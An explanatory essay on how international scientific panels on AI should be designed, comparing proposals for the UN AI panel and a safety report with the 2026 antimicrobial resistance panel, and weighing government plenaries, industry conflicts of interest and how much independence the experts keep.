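Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can be fast, inclusive and scientifically rigorous at once. Including more governments makes the findings easier to accept, but it also slows the work and gives politicians more chances to weaken the findings. They propose letting the UN report be slow and political, and keeping the report on advanced AI separate. The two reports would have shared advisers and joint events, but neither would be held up by the other.

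They warned against a purely technical panel inside the UN, because it might dilute the content on risk without winning governments' commitment. A year later, the General Assembly created a panel much like that. The two AI bodies have since divided the subject roughly as the plan recommended, with a broad UN report and a narrower one on safety. But scientists control both texts, so neither does the political half of the job. The fear of dilution looks less justified so far, since the UN panel's first brief was on the risk of losing control of AI.

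Morse and colleagues wanted to combine both halves in one organisation. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, normally including the leading AI powers, and the council would approve the experts and their final report. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, voted to change it. A single government could record its dissent in a footnote but, unlike in the IPCC, could not block a sentence.

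The Oxford plan is faster than the IPCC's procedure but protects the science less well in one respect. IPCC authors can veto a change that misrepresents the evidence, whereas 27 governments on the plan's council could overrule its experts. The plan is stricter about industry than the final UN resolution. It would bar from the expert committee anyone who currently works for a company or government, or earns large consulting fees from one. People with ties to industry could hold up to three places in each of four working groups and advise through a separate council. The UN created a single panel that admits company employees, and left out the council of states.

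Bommasani sees a different gap, arguing that the International AI Safety Report summarises existing evidence but no institution tries to bring researchers into agreement on AI policy. NeurIPS attracted more than 16,000 people in 2024, so it could reach far more researchers than a panel of 40. He proposes a permanent working group, a special category of papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. These would be cheap to try, and the surveys would show whether opinions had changed.

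A conference is a poor substitute for a panel in other ways. Bommasani acknowledges that companies employ many of the people who attend or lead NeurIPS, and that the conference depends heavily on company money. He would manage these conflicts of interest as NeurIPS does in paper review. A reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to somebody else, but the conference could not exclude everyone with company ties and still represent the field. He also defines legitimacy as including the scientists, a definition that would not satisfy a government that had no part in the process.

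Bommasani worries that having several bodies try to build consensus in parallel will split the field, while Pouget and colleagues think each body can do what the others cannot. Jackson and colleagues offer a reason to keep the scientific work separate even if one body publishes the result. If several teams model the same AI risk under different assumptions, readers can be more confident when the answers are similar, and when they differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter. Teams may also disagree about the size of a risk but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which may be all a government needs to know. The workshop did not recommend a particular institution, and its participants expected that developers and governments would press any overall body to downplay the risks.

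### The case for and against a plenary

Oweke argues that a panel can lose scientific credibility if it is too close to governments, and that its findings can become irrelevant if it is too isolated from them. The IPCC and IPBES address both risks by giving governments and experts separate jobs. Their plenaries set the rules and their bureaus apply them, whereas the UN AI panel's chairs have to do both. If a government or company challenges one of the chairs' rules, they cannot reply that member states agreed to it.

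Governments also gave up a regular way to shape the questions. The developing countries' bloc had wanted more influence, including a larger role in nominating experts, but richer countries opposed this. Governments agreed more on limiting the influence of technology companies and the UN itself. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and some lobby governments to favour them over others. Negotiators therefore restricted the UN to logistical support and drew on staff from several agencies instead of relying on the UN's digital technology office.

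Having a plenary of governments approve the text would give them a stake in the findings, as Pouget and colleagues want, but it would be very hard to do for a yearly report. Any government with a leading AI company could press for milder wording, and small countries might gain less than they hope, since most of the IPCC's members take little part in its decisions. Because AI changes so quickly, the UN was probably right to leave the wording to the experts.

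But governments could have met once to write the panel's rules on conflicts of interest and outside review, without also approving its reports. Ruckert and colleagues similarly recommend a firewall between the political selection of experts and the review of evidence. Governments will have another chance to write such rules at the General Assembly's review in 2027, and by then they will have two annual reporting rounds to learn from.

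Oweke thinks the panel could still succeed without a plenary. Its members are free to choose their own methods, their relationship with governments and the form of their reports. To gain political legitimacy without a plenary, they would have to be open about how they make decisions, show that they are independent and include a range of perspectives.

### A parallel case: antimicrobial resistance

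Health officials recently had much the same argument about antimicrobial resistance (AMR), which researchers estimate directly killed 1.14 million people in 2021. A UN group recommended a scientific panel on AMR in 2019, and others called for an "IPCC for AMR". In 2024 world leaders asked four international organisations, including WHO, to establish such a panel in 2025. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the organisations launched the Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance in Abuja on 7 December 2026.

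Ruckert and colleagues compared two possible designs. Governments would fund an intergovernmental panel and feel some ownership of its advice, but they might interfere with its work or take years to agree to create it. A fully independent panel could start with a few willing funders, but it might run out of money or fail to interest governments. In either case, they wanted the panel to work faster and more cheaply than the IPCC by continually updating its reviews and building on existing research networks.

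An early draft of the panel's founding document included a plenary of governments and experts. In November 2025 the organisers removed the plenary and made a committee of 30 experts the decision-making body. Global Strategy Lab (2025) noted that the new structure was simpler but involved governments less directly. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, welcomed the focus on experts in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025), but objected that governments had become observers with no more standing than any other observer. It was also concerned that poor countries might be unable to pay for travel to the meetings and so would have less influence than rich ones even as observers. It wanted every meeting to allow online participation.

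South Centre also complained that the four founding organisations would both run the secretariat and sit on the expert committee, which could threaten its independence. Negotiators on AI had tried to avoid this problem by limiting the UN to support work. At the launch, WHO's chief scientist said that governments and others could propose topics, which partly addresses the complaint about influence. Unlike the UN AI panel, the AMR panel is also supposed to recommend interventions.

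Both panels therefore began with a comparison to the IPCC but left out its most distinctive feature, government approval of the text. This suggests that the comparison was more useful for winning support for a panel than for designing one.

Edwards and Goh compared six health-related panels to advise the founders of the AMR panel. They concluded that its success may depend less on its internal structure than on its position among existing institutions. They said it should coordinate with those institutions, avoid repeating their work and produce something they can use. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence that structure does not matter. Five of the six panels had similar structures, with an executive, experts and a secretariat, so there was little variation to learn from. The study also did not measure what each panel had achieved.

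The greatest difference between the UN AI panel and the IPCC may be who receives their reports. The IPCC reports to governments that are already negotiating under a climate treaty, while the AI panel reports to the Global Dialogue, where governments do not negotiate binding rules. This could change, as it did for the IPCC, which governments founded four years before they adopted the UN climate convention. For now, regulators such as the EU's AI Office and the national institutes that test AI models are the most able to act on the panel's findings. Before choosing the subjects of its briefs, the panel could ask them what they need to decide in the coming year.
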